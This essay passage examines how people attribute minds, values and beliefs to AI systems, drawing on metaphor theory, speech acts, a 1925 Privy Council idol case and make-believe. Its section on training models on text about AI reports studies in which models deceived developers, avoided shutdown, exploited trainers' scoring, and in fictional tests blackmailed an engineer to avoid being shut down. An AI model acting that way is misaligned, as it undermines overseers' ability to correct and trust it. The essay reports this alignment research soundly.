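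The answers to this test come in degrees. Suppose a user says that a chatbot cares about honesty. He expects it to admit mistakes that nobody has spotted and to tell him the truth when flattery would please him more, but he doesn't think it would mind misleading him. He has made a literal prediction about its behaviour without claiming that it has feelings. Whether "cares" is still a metaphor depends on whether caring requires feeling, and psychologists' and philosophers' definitions of value differ on that.

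### Figdor's literalism

In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Carrie Figdor argues that many psychological words apply literally far beyond human beings. Biologists write that plants, bacteria and even single neurons decide, prefer or anticipate things. Figdor thinks they generally mean this literally, and that the words refer to the same capacities in these organisms and cells as in people. Many philosophers instead take such language to be figurative, or suppose that the words have acquired a weaker technical sense.

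She argues that science changes people's view of what a word applies to. People learn "decide" from human cases, but psychologists have since built mathematical models of deciding. In one, the drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence builds up in favour of one option or the other until it crosses a threshold, and the model predicts both which option a person will choose and how long she will take. The model also fits the behaviour of fruit flies, which take longer to choose between two odours when the odours are harder to tell apart. If the model describes what deciding is, then the flies decide, and agonising over a choice is a feature of how humans decide rather than of deciding itself. Chemists similarly extended the word "salt" from table salt to a large class of compounds, and a chemist who calls copper sulphate a salt is speaking literally.

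Figdor's view limits what the test of inferences can show. A biologist may deny that a fly ever regrets its choices and still mean literally that the fly made a choice. The test can show which implications a speaker accepts, but not whether the ones she rejects were ever part of the word's meaning.

Literalism faces a difficulty because the same equations can describe very different things. The diffusion mathematics used to model decisions also describes a grain of pollen knocked about by water molecules until it touches the side of the glass, and nobody concludes that the grain has decided where to go. A literalist has to say what else is needed, perhaps that the process uses information to control what the creature does next. Machines can meet a condition of that kind. Neuroscientists model the response of dopamine neurons to expected rewards with temporal-difference learning, a method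 computer scientists developed for machines. Anyone who concludes from this model that the neurons literally anticipate a reward will have trouble denying that a program running the same calculation does too.

Literalism helps less with the sentence "The lending program values fairness". The model of choosing between two smells is precise enough for researchers to test on flies, but psychologists' accounts of holding a value are much looser. Until someone has a comparably precise model of holding a value, literalism supports saying that machines anticipate or choose better than it supports saying that they care.

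### How a metaphor dies

A metaphor can also become literal through repeated use, without any scientific discovery. Davidson supposes that bottles did not always literally have mouths. When people first applied the word to bottles, it made them notice a likeness to the mouths of animals. Now a bottle's opening is just one of the things the word applies to, and there is no likeness left to notice. He uses this to argue against hidden metaphorical meanings. If "He was burned up" had once carried a special meaning, the dead metaphor should have preserved it, but the phrase now means only that he was very angry and no longer makes people picture smoke coming out of his ears.

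Black prefers a finer classification of metaphors than dead and alive. He suggests calling a metaphor extinct if nobody could usefully revive it, as with "muscle", which comes from the Latin for a little mouse. A dormant metaphor is one that people seldom notice but could restore, such as the idea of being bound in "obligation". An active metaphor is one that speakers and hearers recognise as a metaphor.

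The machine-learning term "embedding" is an extinct metaphor, or close to it. In ordinary English, to embed a thing is to fix it firmly in something else, like a fossil in rock. In machine learning, an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or an image, and training usually gives similar lists to items that occur in similar contexts. An engineer can work with this definition for years without thinking of rock. The metaphor is only dormant in talk of values "embedded" in technology. Pitt's joke about the colour of an overpass's values works because people can still picture values stuck among the bricks.

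The human sense of "bias" began as a metaphor. The word meant a slant, players of bowls used it for the lopsidedness that makes a bowl curve, and from there it spread to leanings of the mind. It now has several technical senses, including two that a reader can understand without imagining a prejudiced person. In a neural network, a bias is a constant that the network adds to a weighted sum. In statistics, a method of estimation is biased if its errors do not average to zero.

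These senses can differ from the everyday one. Suppose a lending program overestimates every northerner's chance of repaying by ten points and underestimates every southerner's by ten points, and equal numbers apply from each side of town. The errors average zero over all applicants, so the program is unbiased by that measure. A southerner who calls it biased is still right, and she is speaking literally, as a gambler is when he calls a die biased. But when applied to the program, the word still suggests prejudice, as it does when applied to people. A newspaper reader may therefore conclude that the program looks down on southerners, although nobody would draw such a conclusion about a die. The engineers can agree that the program is biased without accepting that it looks down on anyone.

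### Losing sight of the metaphor

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized his own field in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He wrote that his colleagues named parts of their programs after the mental powers they hoped the parts would have, and he called such names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who labels a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to feel that the program understands, without having shown that it does. McDermott suggested that the programmer call it something like G0034 instead, and see whether he could still convince anybody that it carried out some part of understanding.

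The same exercise works for values. Suppose the engineer at the bank has named the term in his code FAIRNESS, and a colleague renames it T7. The program runs as before. Anyone who wants to know what T7 does now has to work it out from the arithmetic, and then argue, without relying on the label, that penalising a gap between districts deserves to be called fairness. That argument may well succeed.

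Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, find the same habit in the current vocabulary of AI. They report that Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling the text a model generates before its answer "thoughts" or "reasoning traces". Kambhampati and colleagues prefer "intermediate computations" because they think the mental terms have led even experts to overrate the models. "Hallucination" has drawn similar criticism, since it suggests that a system perceived the world and then stopped perceiving it correctly. Mills and Angell propose "mirage", which places the illusion in the user, while other writers prefer "confabulation" or "bullshit". Freire and colleagues note that these replacements bring metaphorical assumptions of their own. Sceptical metaphors can also mislead. Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots"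 to warn against inferring understanding from fluency, but some readers have taken the phrase to mean that the models have no capacities or internal structure at all.

In 2022, when chatbots built on language models were new to most people, Shanahan advised writers to keep reminding themselves how these systems work. He thought that everyday shorthand about machines is safe as long as everyone knows it is shorthand, but that people might lose sight of this with language models because their behaviour is often so human-like. A bare language model estimates what is likely to come next in a stretch of text. If Alice says that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi is south of Rwanda, she is using a figure of speech, and Shanahan thought the same of anyone who said it about a bare model. He also argued that knowing which words tend to follow others is different from knowing facts. A model may register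 that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that it therefore knows that twinkle twinkle little.

Shanahan judged that the simple question-answering systems of 2022 had no beliefs, properly speaking, because they could not check their words against a shared world. But he distinguished the bare model from the larger system around it, and left open whether more elaborate systems might have beliefs. Some readers took him for a reductionist. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan 2024) rejects that reading and says that it becomes increasingly appropriate to speak of belief without caveats as systems become more sophisticated. We therefore can't assume that his verdict on the 2022 systems holds for later ones, but his advice to look at how a system works before choosing the word still applies.

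How much harm careless wording does is partly an empirical question. Freire and colleagues report that Petersen and Almor found that describing AI systems as agents or as instruments influences how people divide responsibility for harm between a system and its creators. When bank staff say "The program decided to refuse you", their wording may therefore affect whom the customer holds responsible. Freire and colleagues also review a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, in which participants who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice. Those who credited it with more emotion were, if anything, slightly less likely to. Freire and colleagues note that the study does not show that these beliefs caused the difference. Still, it gives some reason to think that "The chatbot knows" encourages more reliance than "The chatbot feels", even though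 the second sounds more extravagant.

### Why people keep talking this way

Mental words are often the shortest accurate way to say what a machine will do, and critics of the habit tend to concede this. Shanahan calls them useful shorthand for processes whose details people don't know or care about, and Freire and colleagues accept them when the speaker makes their scope explicit. They repeat Dennett's example of a chess program. To predict its next move, it is more practical to say that it wants to protect its queen than to describe the program's workings. (Interpretationists go further and hold that a system has a desire if attributing it predicts behaviour well enough.)

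The cautious wording can be less informative. Freire and colleagues cite the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's suggestion that people say "The AI system's output contains that answer" instead of "The AI system knows the answer". But the first sentence is also true of a system that made a lucky guess. "Knows" leads the hearer to expect the right answer again when somebody rewords the question. The word misleads him if the system then fails, but if it succeeds, "knows" has conveyed a fact that the cautious wording left out.

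Saying that a chatbot cares about honesty raises more expectations of this kind, so the claim needs more testing to justify it. A speaker who has done only some of that testing can say what it covered: "It cares about honesty, in the sense that it corrects mistakes I haven't noticed, but I've never tried it on a question where I wanted to hear the wrong answer."

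## Performative attribution: when saying it helps to make it so

When the bank's directors voted to include fairness in the lending program's charter, their vote was a performative utterance. It set the standard the program had to meet, so they did not need to test anything first, and they didn't. Sociologists have borrowed the word "performative" for something different, a description that comes true because people act on it. The two senses are easy to confuse when the thing described is a language model.

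### Austin's conditions

In his 1955 Harvard lectures, Austin set out the conditions a performative utterance must meet to avoid misfiring. There must be an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, the people and circumstances must be right for it, and the participants must carry it out correctly and completely. Some procedures also require certain intentions, and Austin counted it as an abuse to lack them or to have them and later fail to act on them.

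In one of Austin's examples, a man walks up to a new ship, smashes the bottle against it and names it the *Mr. Stalin*. He has not named the ship, because nobody chose him to do it. Austin also mentions Anatole France's story of a saint who baptises penguins. The saint has the authority and says the right words, but it is doubtful whether anyone can baptise a penguin.

The penguin example raises a difficulty for artifacts because a procedure must be applicable to its object. The bank's charter meets this condition, since boards regularly set standards for the equipment their staff use. If the directors voted to give the program a pension, they might have the authority to do so and word the motion correctly, but nobody would know what counted as paying it.

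### Searle on declarations and status functions

In 1975 John Searle, Austin's former student, classified utterances by their direction of fit, which is whether the words have to match the world or the world has to match the words. A statement should match the world. With an order or a promise, someone is supposed to change the world to match the words. A declaration works in both directions at once. When the chair says "The meeting is adjourned", she adjourns it by representing it as adjourned.

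In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle used the formula "X counts as Y in context C" to describe what many declarations create. A piece of printed paper (X) counts as a twenty-pound note (Y) in the United Kingdom (C). He called this a status function, which a thing can perform only because people collectively accept its status, and not through its physical structure alone. He imagined a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. At first the wall keeps strangers out because they cannot climb it. It later crumbles to a line of stones that anybody could step across, but if the tribe and its neighbours still treat the line as a boundary, it continues to keep strangers out.

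Collective acceptance mostly creates rights, duties and permissions, which Searle called deontic powers. The neighbours acquire a duty to stay outside the boundary, and they lose that duty if everyone stops recognising it. A village could not save a crumbling sea dike in this way, because whether the dike holds does not depend on what people accept.

Some declarations also require the speaker to settle a question of fact. An umpire who calls a batter out is supposed to base the call on what happened, but the batter is out even if the call is wrong. Searle attributes this to some institutions' need for an authority whose decision ends the argument.

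### The idol in Mullick v Mullick

A lawsuit over a family idol in Calcutta shows how much legal status can do for an artifact. The case reached the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for British India, where Shaw (1925) gave the judgment in *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick*. Mutty Lal Mullick, a wealthy Hindu, had installed and consecrated the idol in his house before his death in 1846. In 1888 his adopted son Jadulal dedicated a building to its worship. The deed forbade anyone to remove the idol unless the family provided another building of at least the same value.

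Jadulal's three sons later took turns conducting the worship for a year each. The second son, Pramatha, moved the idol to his own house for his turns in 1911 and 1914. When his turn came again in 1917, his brother Pradyumna, who had since come of age, objected, relying on the deed.

In the lower court, a barrister had argued that Mutty Lal treated his idols as personal property and left them to Jadulal outright. When pressed, he said that Jadulal could have thrown them into the river. Shaw refused to reduce a family idol to a "mere moveable chattel". He wrote that, by long-established authority, a Hindu idol was a "juristic entity" that could sue and be sued. The shebait, the person in charge of its worship, managed its affairs with powers like those of the manager of an infant heir's estate. Jadulal's deed had therefore given the idol a building but did not dispose of the idol itself. Shaw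 concluded that "the will of the idol in regard to location must be respected". The idol expressed its will through the shebait, who could move it so long as the family could still worship it reverently and properly.

In Searle's formula, the image counted as a legal person in the courts of British India. That status was older than the Privy Council's 1925 ruling, in which Shaw described the doctrine as already firmly established and dated the duties owed to an idol from its consecration. The ruling changed the position of the people around the idol. It set aside both lower courts' decrees and sent the case back. Shaw had noticed that the brothers were contesting their own rights while nobody represented the idol, though the result might vitally affect its interests. He wanted the court in Calcutta to appoint a disinterested "next friend" to appear for it. The women of the family, who could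 worship the idol but not manage it, were also to join the case, and there was to be a scheme for regulating the worship.

The ruling did not physically change the image, and no examination of the image could have shown where it wanted to be. For the court's purposes, evidence about its will was evidence about the shebait's decision and the family's access to worship. Worshippers may well mean more than this. Shaw quoted an Indian judge's account of how they treat the deity as the living master of the house, with changes of clothes, meals and a time for rest. His ruling is compatible with their belief, but a judge who did not share it could have ruled the same way. A legislature could make a chatbot a legal person in much the same way, and a lawyer could then speak correctly of the chatbot's interests without having learned anything about how it works.

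### Engineers who agree on a name

Agreement can also change less than this. In *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) imagine computer scientists working on Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system. The team agrees to say that one part of the software is "defending Israeli lives", because those lines of code determine the position of Hamas's missiles.

This is a stipulation about how to use a phrase. Searle counted definitions as a special case of declarations, because they need no institution beyond language and what they change is language. Once the phrase is defined, an engineer who says "Defending Israeli lives crashed last night" is making an ordinary factual report about those lines of code, and her colleagues can check it against the logs. The report would mean the same if the team had given the lines any other name. The definition gives nobody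 a duty to protect anyone, though the defence ministry might have created such a duty by adopting the phrase as an official requirement.

The engineers have a reason for choosing the name, since finding a missile's position helps to intercept it. But they could keep the name even if every missile got through one night, whereas someone who had meant the same phrase as a description would have to account for the failure. Outsiders may take the name for a description, which is the danger Johnson and Verdicchio warn of.

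### Descriptions that cause their own truth

When sociologists of finance call economic theory "performative", they mean that using a theory can help make it true, not that economists have the authority to declare prices. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), Donald MacKenzie studied the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. The formula appeared in 1973, the year an options exchange opened in Chicago. Prices there fitted the formula poorly at first but later came to fit it well. MacKenzie argues that the formula helped cause this change. Traders carried sheets of theoretical prices onto the floor, bought options that looked cheap by the formula and sold those that looked expensive, which moved prices toward it.

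This took thousands of trades, not an announcement, and other changes may have helped, such as cheaper trading, which made the formula's assumptions more realistic. The result was also reversible, as the fit worsened after the crash of 1987. MacKenzie calls it "counterperformativity" when using a model makes the world less like the model.

The philosopher Ian Hacking described something related in people, which he called a looping effect. When doctors or officials classify people, those people may learn of the classification and change how they behave, and the experts then have to revise it. One of his examples was multiple personality, where patients showed more personalities as clinicians came to expect them. Hacking contrasted such cases with quarks, which stay the same whatever physicists call them.

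Most artifacts, like quarks, are not directly changed by what people say about them. Calling a bridge racist may lead a city to rebuild it, but the words affect the bridge only through the builders. A language model is unusual because developers make it out of text, and some of that text may be about language models. Hacking's loops usually depend on people's awareness of how others classify them. A loop can form without this awareness in a model, because training adjusts the model's internal numbers to predict the text whether or not the model understands that the text is about itself.

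### Training models on text about AI

People have written a great deal about AI systems that deceive or overpower their makers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such writing makes models more likely to behave that way. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model's training data was ordinary web text, and another's was web text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two used the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems in one model's documents chose the misaligned action, such as deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown, while those in the other's chose the aligned action and explained why they had avoided the alternative.

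The researchers then presented 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. For the other 1,503, drawn from textbooks, the researchers wrote no documents, to find out whether any effect would spread. These are the rates at which the models picked the misaligned action before any further training:

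| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most material about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The flattering documents had a large effect, even on questions they did not cover, while the unflattering ones had a small effect, and only on the questions they covered. This difference counts somewhat against the simple view that models become whatever people say they are, although ordinary web text may already contain so much about misbehaving AI that another 1% adds little.

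Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, the further training that developers normally use to turn a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to correct. This resembles the pattern MacKenzie described, since the descriptions of misaligned AI helped make themselves false. But adding such documents only late in the initial training could produce increases in misalignment that survived post-training.

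Their models were small, and they could not afford to repeat the runs with different random starting points. They also acknowledge that a choice between two written options is a simplistic test. A model that picks the honest option has in effect predicted what an AI assistant would do, and it might still deceive somebody during a long task. The aligned documents also gave reasons as well as descriptions, so the model may have learned from worked examples of good judgment.

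In 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came closer to isolating the effect of description. They trained models on documents that discussed either Claude's supposed tendency to exploit flaws in how its trainers score it or its supposed refusal to do so, without demonstrating either. They reported that the first kind of document made the behaviour more common and the second made it less common. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a similar design. The researchers generated 2,500 documents from a template stating that empathy for non-human beings arises on its own in any AI system trained to help people, avoid harm and tell the truth. The documents never stated that the model should care about animals. The claim about empathy might have been false of every existing AI system when the researchers wrote the template, but if the method works,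 training a model on the documents makes the claim true of that model.

Text can also change a model without describing it. *Social Priors* (2026) concerns how descriptions of the people who use AI affect a model's readiness to trust and cooperate. Such a description is not self-fulfilling, because it describes the users but changes the model.

### What Anthropic's constitution declares

Anthropic describes its models partly to make the descriptions come true. Late in 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. The document was not in the instructions that accompany each conversation. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the document was part of the model's training, and that the company published the full text on 21 January 2026.

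In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic declares that the document has final authority over any instruction or guideline that conflicts with it. The company also promises, among other things, to explain its reasoning to Claude and to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it. It apologises too, which is one of Austin's stock examples of a performative, but only if Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally) and Anthropic is adding unnecessarily to its burdens. The "if" avoids the problem with the penguins, since nobody can apologise to something that cannot be wronged. Readers can hold Anthropic to its promises whatever Claude turns out to be, because the company made them in public.

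Anthropic also stipulates a special sense of the pronoun "it" for Claude, which does not imply that Claude is a mere object.

Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, pick out Anthropic's statement that the constitution "both expresses and shapes who Claude is". A text that expresses Claude's character should match Claude, while one that shapes it is supposed to make Claude match the text. Searle's declarations do both at once, but Anthropic does not claim to have made one. In the preface, Anthropic calls the constitution a detailed description of its intentions, says that the content shapes Claude's behaviour through training, and warns that the behaviour might not always reflect the ideals. In the body, it allows that some of its intentions for Claude's values may go unrealised, and hopes that the document will still help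 to keep Claude safe if so. It closes by offering a description of values and character that it hopes Claude will recognise as its own.

A hope of this kind needs a mechanism, and researchers can measure how well it works. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on fictional scenarios in which earlier models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably. With a large, well-constructed set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These were experimental models, so the figures do not describe the versions of Claude that the public uses.

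Some of the documents stated what Anthropic wants Claude to be like (a wish), others what Claude tends to be like (a description), and others what Claude prefers (an attribution of a preference). The researchers also converted each set into conversations, but in every case the documents taught the content of the constitution better. Kutasov and colleagues warn, however, that a model may memorise the constitution without internalising it. Opus 4.5's recital for Weiss showed that a text had influenced the model, which is weaker evidence of internalisation than good conduct in a situation the text does not mention.

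Examples of good behaviour were not enough by themselves either. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to act badly in scenarios much like the test, and the average rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also gave the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios so close to the test did not improve results on separate checks of the model's conduct, so a low rate on the test may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in other situations. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, produced equally good results on the test and better results on an independent assessment.

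It can be hard to tell which part of such training produces its effect. To help find out, *Constitutional adapters* (2026) uses two bodies of synthetic text, one based on a 2026 revision of Claude's constitution and the other on an invented handbook about careful work, which imitates the constitution's structure and tone but leaves out ethics, honesty and AI. If both produced the same improvement, the values described could hardly be the cause. Developers can also add stages that do not rely on description. The training in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) starts with documents about a constitution's rules, continues with example answers that follow them, and ends with 60 steps of reinforcement learning, in which another model checks each answer against the constitution to determine the reward.

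Nobody could report a figure like 19% for the clause on final authority. That clause took effect when Anthropic adopted it, and an employee who wrote a conflicting guideline the next morning would already have been in breach. A disposition to be honest, or to refrain from blackmail, has to come about through some process that changes the model, and afterwards anyone with access can test for it. (How far such tests reveal a model's values is a harder question.)

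Anthropic comes closest to blurring this difference where it discusses Claude's flaws. It suggests that, from Claude's perspective, commitment to safety and ethics may be partly a matter of "choice and self-interpretation" and not just a fact that already existed. It is uncertain whether a model can choose in the required sense, but people do make some things true of themselves in this way. A smoker can make a resolution to quit just by deciding to, and telling her friends may help her keep it, but it will take a few months to find out whether she has stopped smoking.

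## Fanciful attribution: make-believe about machines

A child who plays bank on her mother's laptop can't say just anything about the lending program, because her playmate may object that she has got the game wrong. The philosopher Kendall Walton explained how this works in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), and several philosophers have since applied his theory to what people do when they talk to chatbots.

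### Props and rules

In Walton's best-known example, two boys walking in a wood agree that tree stumps are bears. This agreement is a rule of the kind Walton calls a principle of generation, and it makes the stumps props, real objects that determine what the players are to imagine. In the game, a stump on the path makes it true that a bear is blocking their way, and a stump hidden in a thicket makes it true that there is a bear neither boy has noticed. If one boy mistakes a mossy boulder for a stump and shouts that he has seen a bear, he is wrong even within the game.

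Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, explains that something is true in a game if the players are supposed to imagine it. On this theory, such "truth" is not a kind of truth, just as a fake Breughel is not a kind of Breughel. A prop also need not have been made for the game. An actor can stab Caesar with a banana, regardless of why it was grown. In Walton's own imagined example, cracks in a rock happen to spell out the beginning of a story about three bears, which a passer-by could enjoy although nobody wrote it.

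People can be moved by what they only imagine. A man watching a horror film about snakes may feel his heart race, but he doesn't warn the person in the next seat. Walton calls such states quasi-emotions because they come from make-believe, not from a belief in any danger. Voinea, Register and colleagues, in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), stress that people really feel them.

### The sulking car and the stubborn program

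Suppose the family car won't start, and the daughter says it is sulking because nobody wished it goodnight. Her rule is that the car sulks until the engine starts, and then it has forgiven everyone. She pats the seat and apologises. She cares about the car's feelings, which exist only in the game, and about the engine only because it determines what happens next in the story. Walton calls this content-oriented make-believe.

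Suppose an engineer has changed a program's settings four times and gotten the same error each time. She tells a colleague that the program is being stubborn. If he played along and suggested an apology, he would miss her point that the settings are probably not the cause. This is prop-oriented make-believe, in which people use a game to learn or convey something about the prop, in this case the program. In Walton's example, someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. The hearer imagines Italy as a boot only as a way to find the town on a map.

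Walton used this idea to explain some metaphors. The speaker hints at a game in which the thing she is talking about would be a prop, and conveys that it has the features that would make her statement true in that game. Nobody has to play the game. The engineer's colleague only has to recognise what a program would need to do to count as stubborn in it. The explanation works better for practical remarks like the engineer's than for Romeo's remark that Juliet is the sun, because it is hard to say which of Juliet's features would make her the sun in a game.

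The difference depends on what the speaker is interested in, so a listener can't detect it from the words alone. A father who notices that his daughter says the car is "sulking" only on damp mornings may learn something about the ignition from her game, though she isn't trying to tell him about it. A better test is to ask what would count against the remark. The engineer would be wrong if the logs showed that her second change had altered the output. The girl could keep her story even if a mechanic found a flat battery, by replying that the car had let it go flat on purpose.

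### Chatbots as fictional characters

Mallory applies Walton's theory to a puzzle about meaning. Many philosophical theories imply that a chatbot's outputs mean nothing. Some require the right causal or social links between a speaker's words and earlier uses of them. Others require an intention to communicate, or the ability to follow a convention, which only a speaker who could have done otherwise has. Mallory assumes that the chatbots of 2023 failed these tests, though he allows that later systems might pass them. Yet somebody who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso can learn that it is Ouagadougou. Mallory proposes that the outputs are literally meaningless but have a meaning within a game of make-believe, in which a fictional character produces them.

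Mallory's main example is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program. It played a therapist called DOCTOR, largely by repeating what people typed and asking questions about it. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that the program could induce delusional thinking in normal people. Mallory disagrees. If the secretary had really believed that DOCTOR was intelligent, she would presumably have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death. He admits that Weizenbaum was there and he was not, and her wish for privacy fits either explanation.

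Games of make-believe can also inform people about the world. According to Mallory, someone using a pocket calculator makes believe that she is asking it a question and that the marks on the screen are its answer. She can rely on the marks because they consistently match correct arithmetic. A Ouija board also supports a game of question and answer, but nothing connects its letters to the facts. The make-believe therefore explains how people interpret a device, but whether they learn anything from it depends on how reliable the device is. When a woman tells her friend "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm", Siri says this only within the game, but the friend can still learn when the film starts.

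Mallory's claim that the outputs are literally meaningless is hard to accept if, as Searle held, sentences get their meaning from the people who use the language. But the make-believe reading doesn't depend on that claim. Even if the words have their ordinary meaning, a user who reads "I'm so glad you asked" as coming from somebody glad may be pretending that there is such a person. Mallory's treatment of calculators is less convincing, since most people seem to read the display as they would read a ruler, without imagining that anyone has answered them.

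Other fictionalists think that users imagine much more than just a speaker. Tom Roberts, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, argues in a 2026 paper that people who talk with an AI often make believe that it is an autonomous agent with thoughts and experiences (abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News, *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*). The pretence can extend beyond the conversation. A user may ask a chatbot what it has been doing all day, much as viewers of a sitcom suppose that the characters go on working and quarrelling between episodes.

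If users really believed in this life, some of their behaviour would be strange. The University of Exeter's *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* summarises Roberts's view that people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory and do not worry that it is lonely while they are away. Some users are more attached than this suggests. When the company behind the companion chatbot Replika restricted erotic role-play in 2023, users wrote about the change as if they had lost a partner. But people also grieve for characters in novels, and these users really had lost a conversation that was part of their daily routine.

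Some chatbot users say they are pretending. Voinea and colleagues discuss a woman, Ayrin, who customised ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend, Leo. She said she did not believe Leo was real, but that his effects on her life were real. Another user, who had a chatbot imitate a dead person, said, "I just wanted to pretend it was really him".

### Users who are not pretending

Fictionalism is less plausible as an account of everyone. Mallory accepts that a person who argues with a bot online, thinking it is human, is simply mistaken. Other people know they are talking to a machine but sincerely think it has a mind. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He meant this as a claim about the model, and his critics were right to respond with reasons.

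He may be less unusual than fictionalists expect. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) describes a striking increase in the attribution of minds to AI systems. *The Language Trap* reports a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, in which two thirds of the American adults surveyed attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. A survey respondent is not chatting with the program, so it is unclear what game of make-believe her answer could be part of. But she may be hedging rather than convinced.

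A fictionalist might reply that people can pretend without noticing. Someone who says "You're welcome" to a supermarket checkout need not be telling herself a story about it. This is true, but if people can pretend while sincerely denying it, we need a way other than asking them to tell pretence from belief. Mallory proposes looking at the person's other attitudes and at how she treats evidence. Suppose a user says her chatbot suffers when she ignores it. If she believes this, she has a reason to stay up talking to it when she would rather sleep, and to object when the company retires it. If she is only imagining it, she can stop whenever it becomes inconvenient.

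Some users would probably count as believers by this test and others as players, and many may move between the two. Mallory offers only make-believe and mass delusion as options, which leaves out people with no settled view. Calling the belief that a chatbot has a mind a delusion also assumes that the belief is false, which a theory of what users are doing cannot show.

### Characters that answer back

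Voinea and colleagues call a chatbot's text a responsive prop. A reader cannot ask Sherlock Holmes a question that Conan Doyle did not think of, but Ayrin's messages affected what the chatbot generated, and its replies added to the story. For example, they made it true in the game that Leo had two other lovers.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that characters simulated by language models are not mere fictions. They think it plausible that such a character has beliefs, desires and intentions, though they take no position on whether it is conscious. They are responding to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who calls the lasting companion an illusion because ten exchanges in one conversation might run on ten copies of a model in ten data centres. Like a fictionalist, Birch denies that the companion has a mind,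 but he thinks users risk making a mistake, whereas a fictionalist thinks many of them are playing. Keeling and Street answer that the character emerges from the conversation and isn't inside any of the copies. It emerges as the user and the model each keep track of what the character thinks and wants, and the record of the conversation passes from one copy to the next.

They argue for attributing a mind to the character on the grounds that this makes the conversation easier to predict. For the sake of argument, they assume the interpretationist view that predictive success is enough for having mental states. In practice, nobody could predict a conversation by calculating what happens in the model's circuits and the user's brain. It is far easier to predict that a pirate character who wants to protect his treasure will avoid saying where he buried it. They contrast this with the film *Cast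 Away* (2000), in which Chuck, alone on an island, befriends a volleyball he calls Wilson. Wilson's supposed thoughts do not help predict anything the ball does, since Chuck supplies them all, but a chatbot character can refuse a request or take the story somewhere the user did not foresee.

Predictive value can't be the whole argument, however, because attributing mental states to characters in human role-play has predictive value too. Keeling and Street imagine a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum has to think about what the queen wants in order to anticipate her next move, and Roberta's own kindness would mislead him. Keeling and Street concluded in an earlier version of the paper that the queen and the bard have minds, but they deny it in the revised version because the two players' minds explain the game more simply and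 more robustly than four minds would. They think chatbots are different, and reject both the view that the user is pretending alone and the view that the model is a minded player voicing a mindless character.

If the queen has no mind, then a character's desires can be very useful for following a game even though nobody has them. The fictionalist can therefore suggest a simpler account of the chatbot, in which there is a user with a mind and a program that continues the text as the character would. This account predicts that the pirate will be evasive about his treasure. It also predicts what will happen when the user asks the program to drop the pirate voice and help with her tax return, which can't be predicted from the pirate's desires. Similarly, facts about Roberta explain why the queen falls silent when the doorbell rings.

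Keeling and Street could object that "as the character would" brings the pirate's psychology back into the explanation. It does, but so does any useful account of how Roberta plays the queen. The objection would be stronger if the only good explanation of how the program keeps the pirate consistent were that it, too, thinks about what he wants. The fictionalist might then have to accept that the program has some kind of mind, but it would be the player's mind, not the pirate's. So the fictionalist can defend the claim that the character is fictional without showing that the machine is mindless.

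The character's ability to surprise people doesn't matter much either. A boulder surprised the boys in the wood, and a stump can turn up where nobody expected a bear. A chatbot's surprises are more impressive because they are in character, but so are the speeches Callum improvises for the bard, who has no mind on the revised view.

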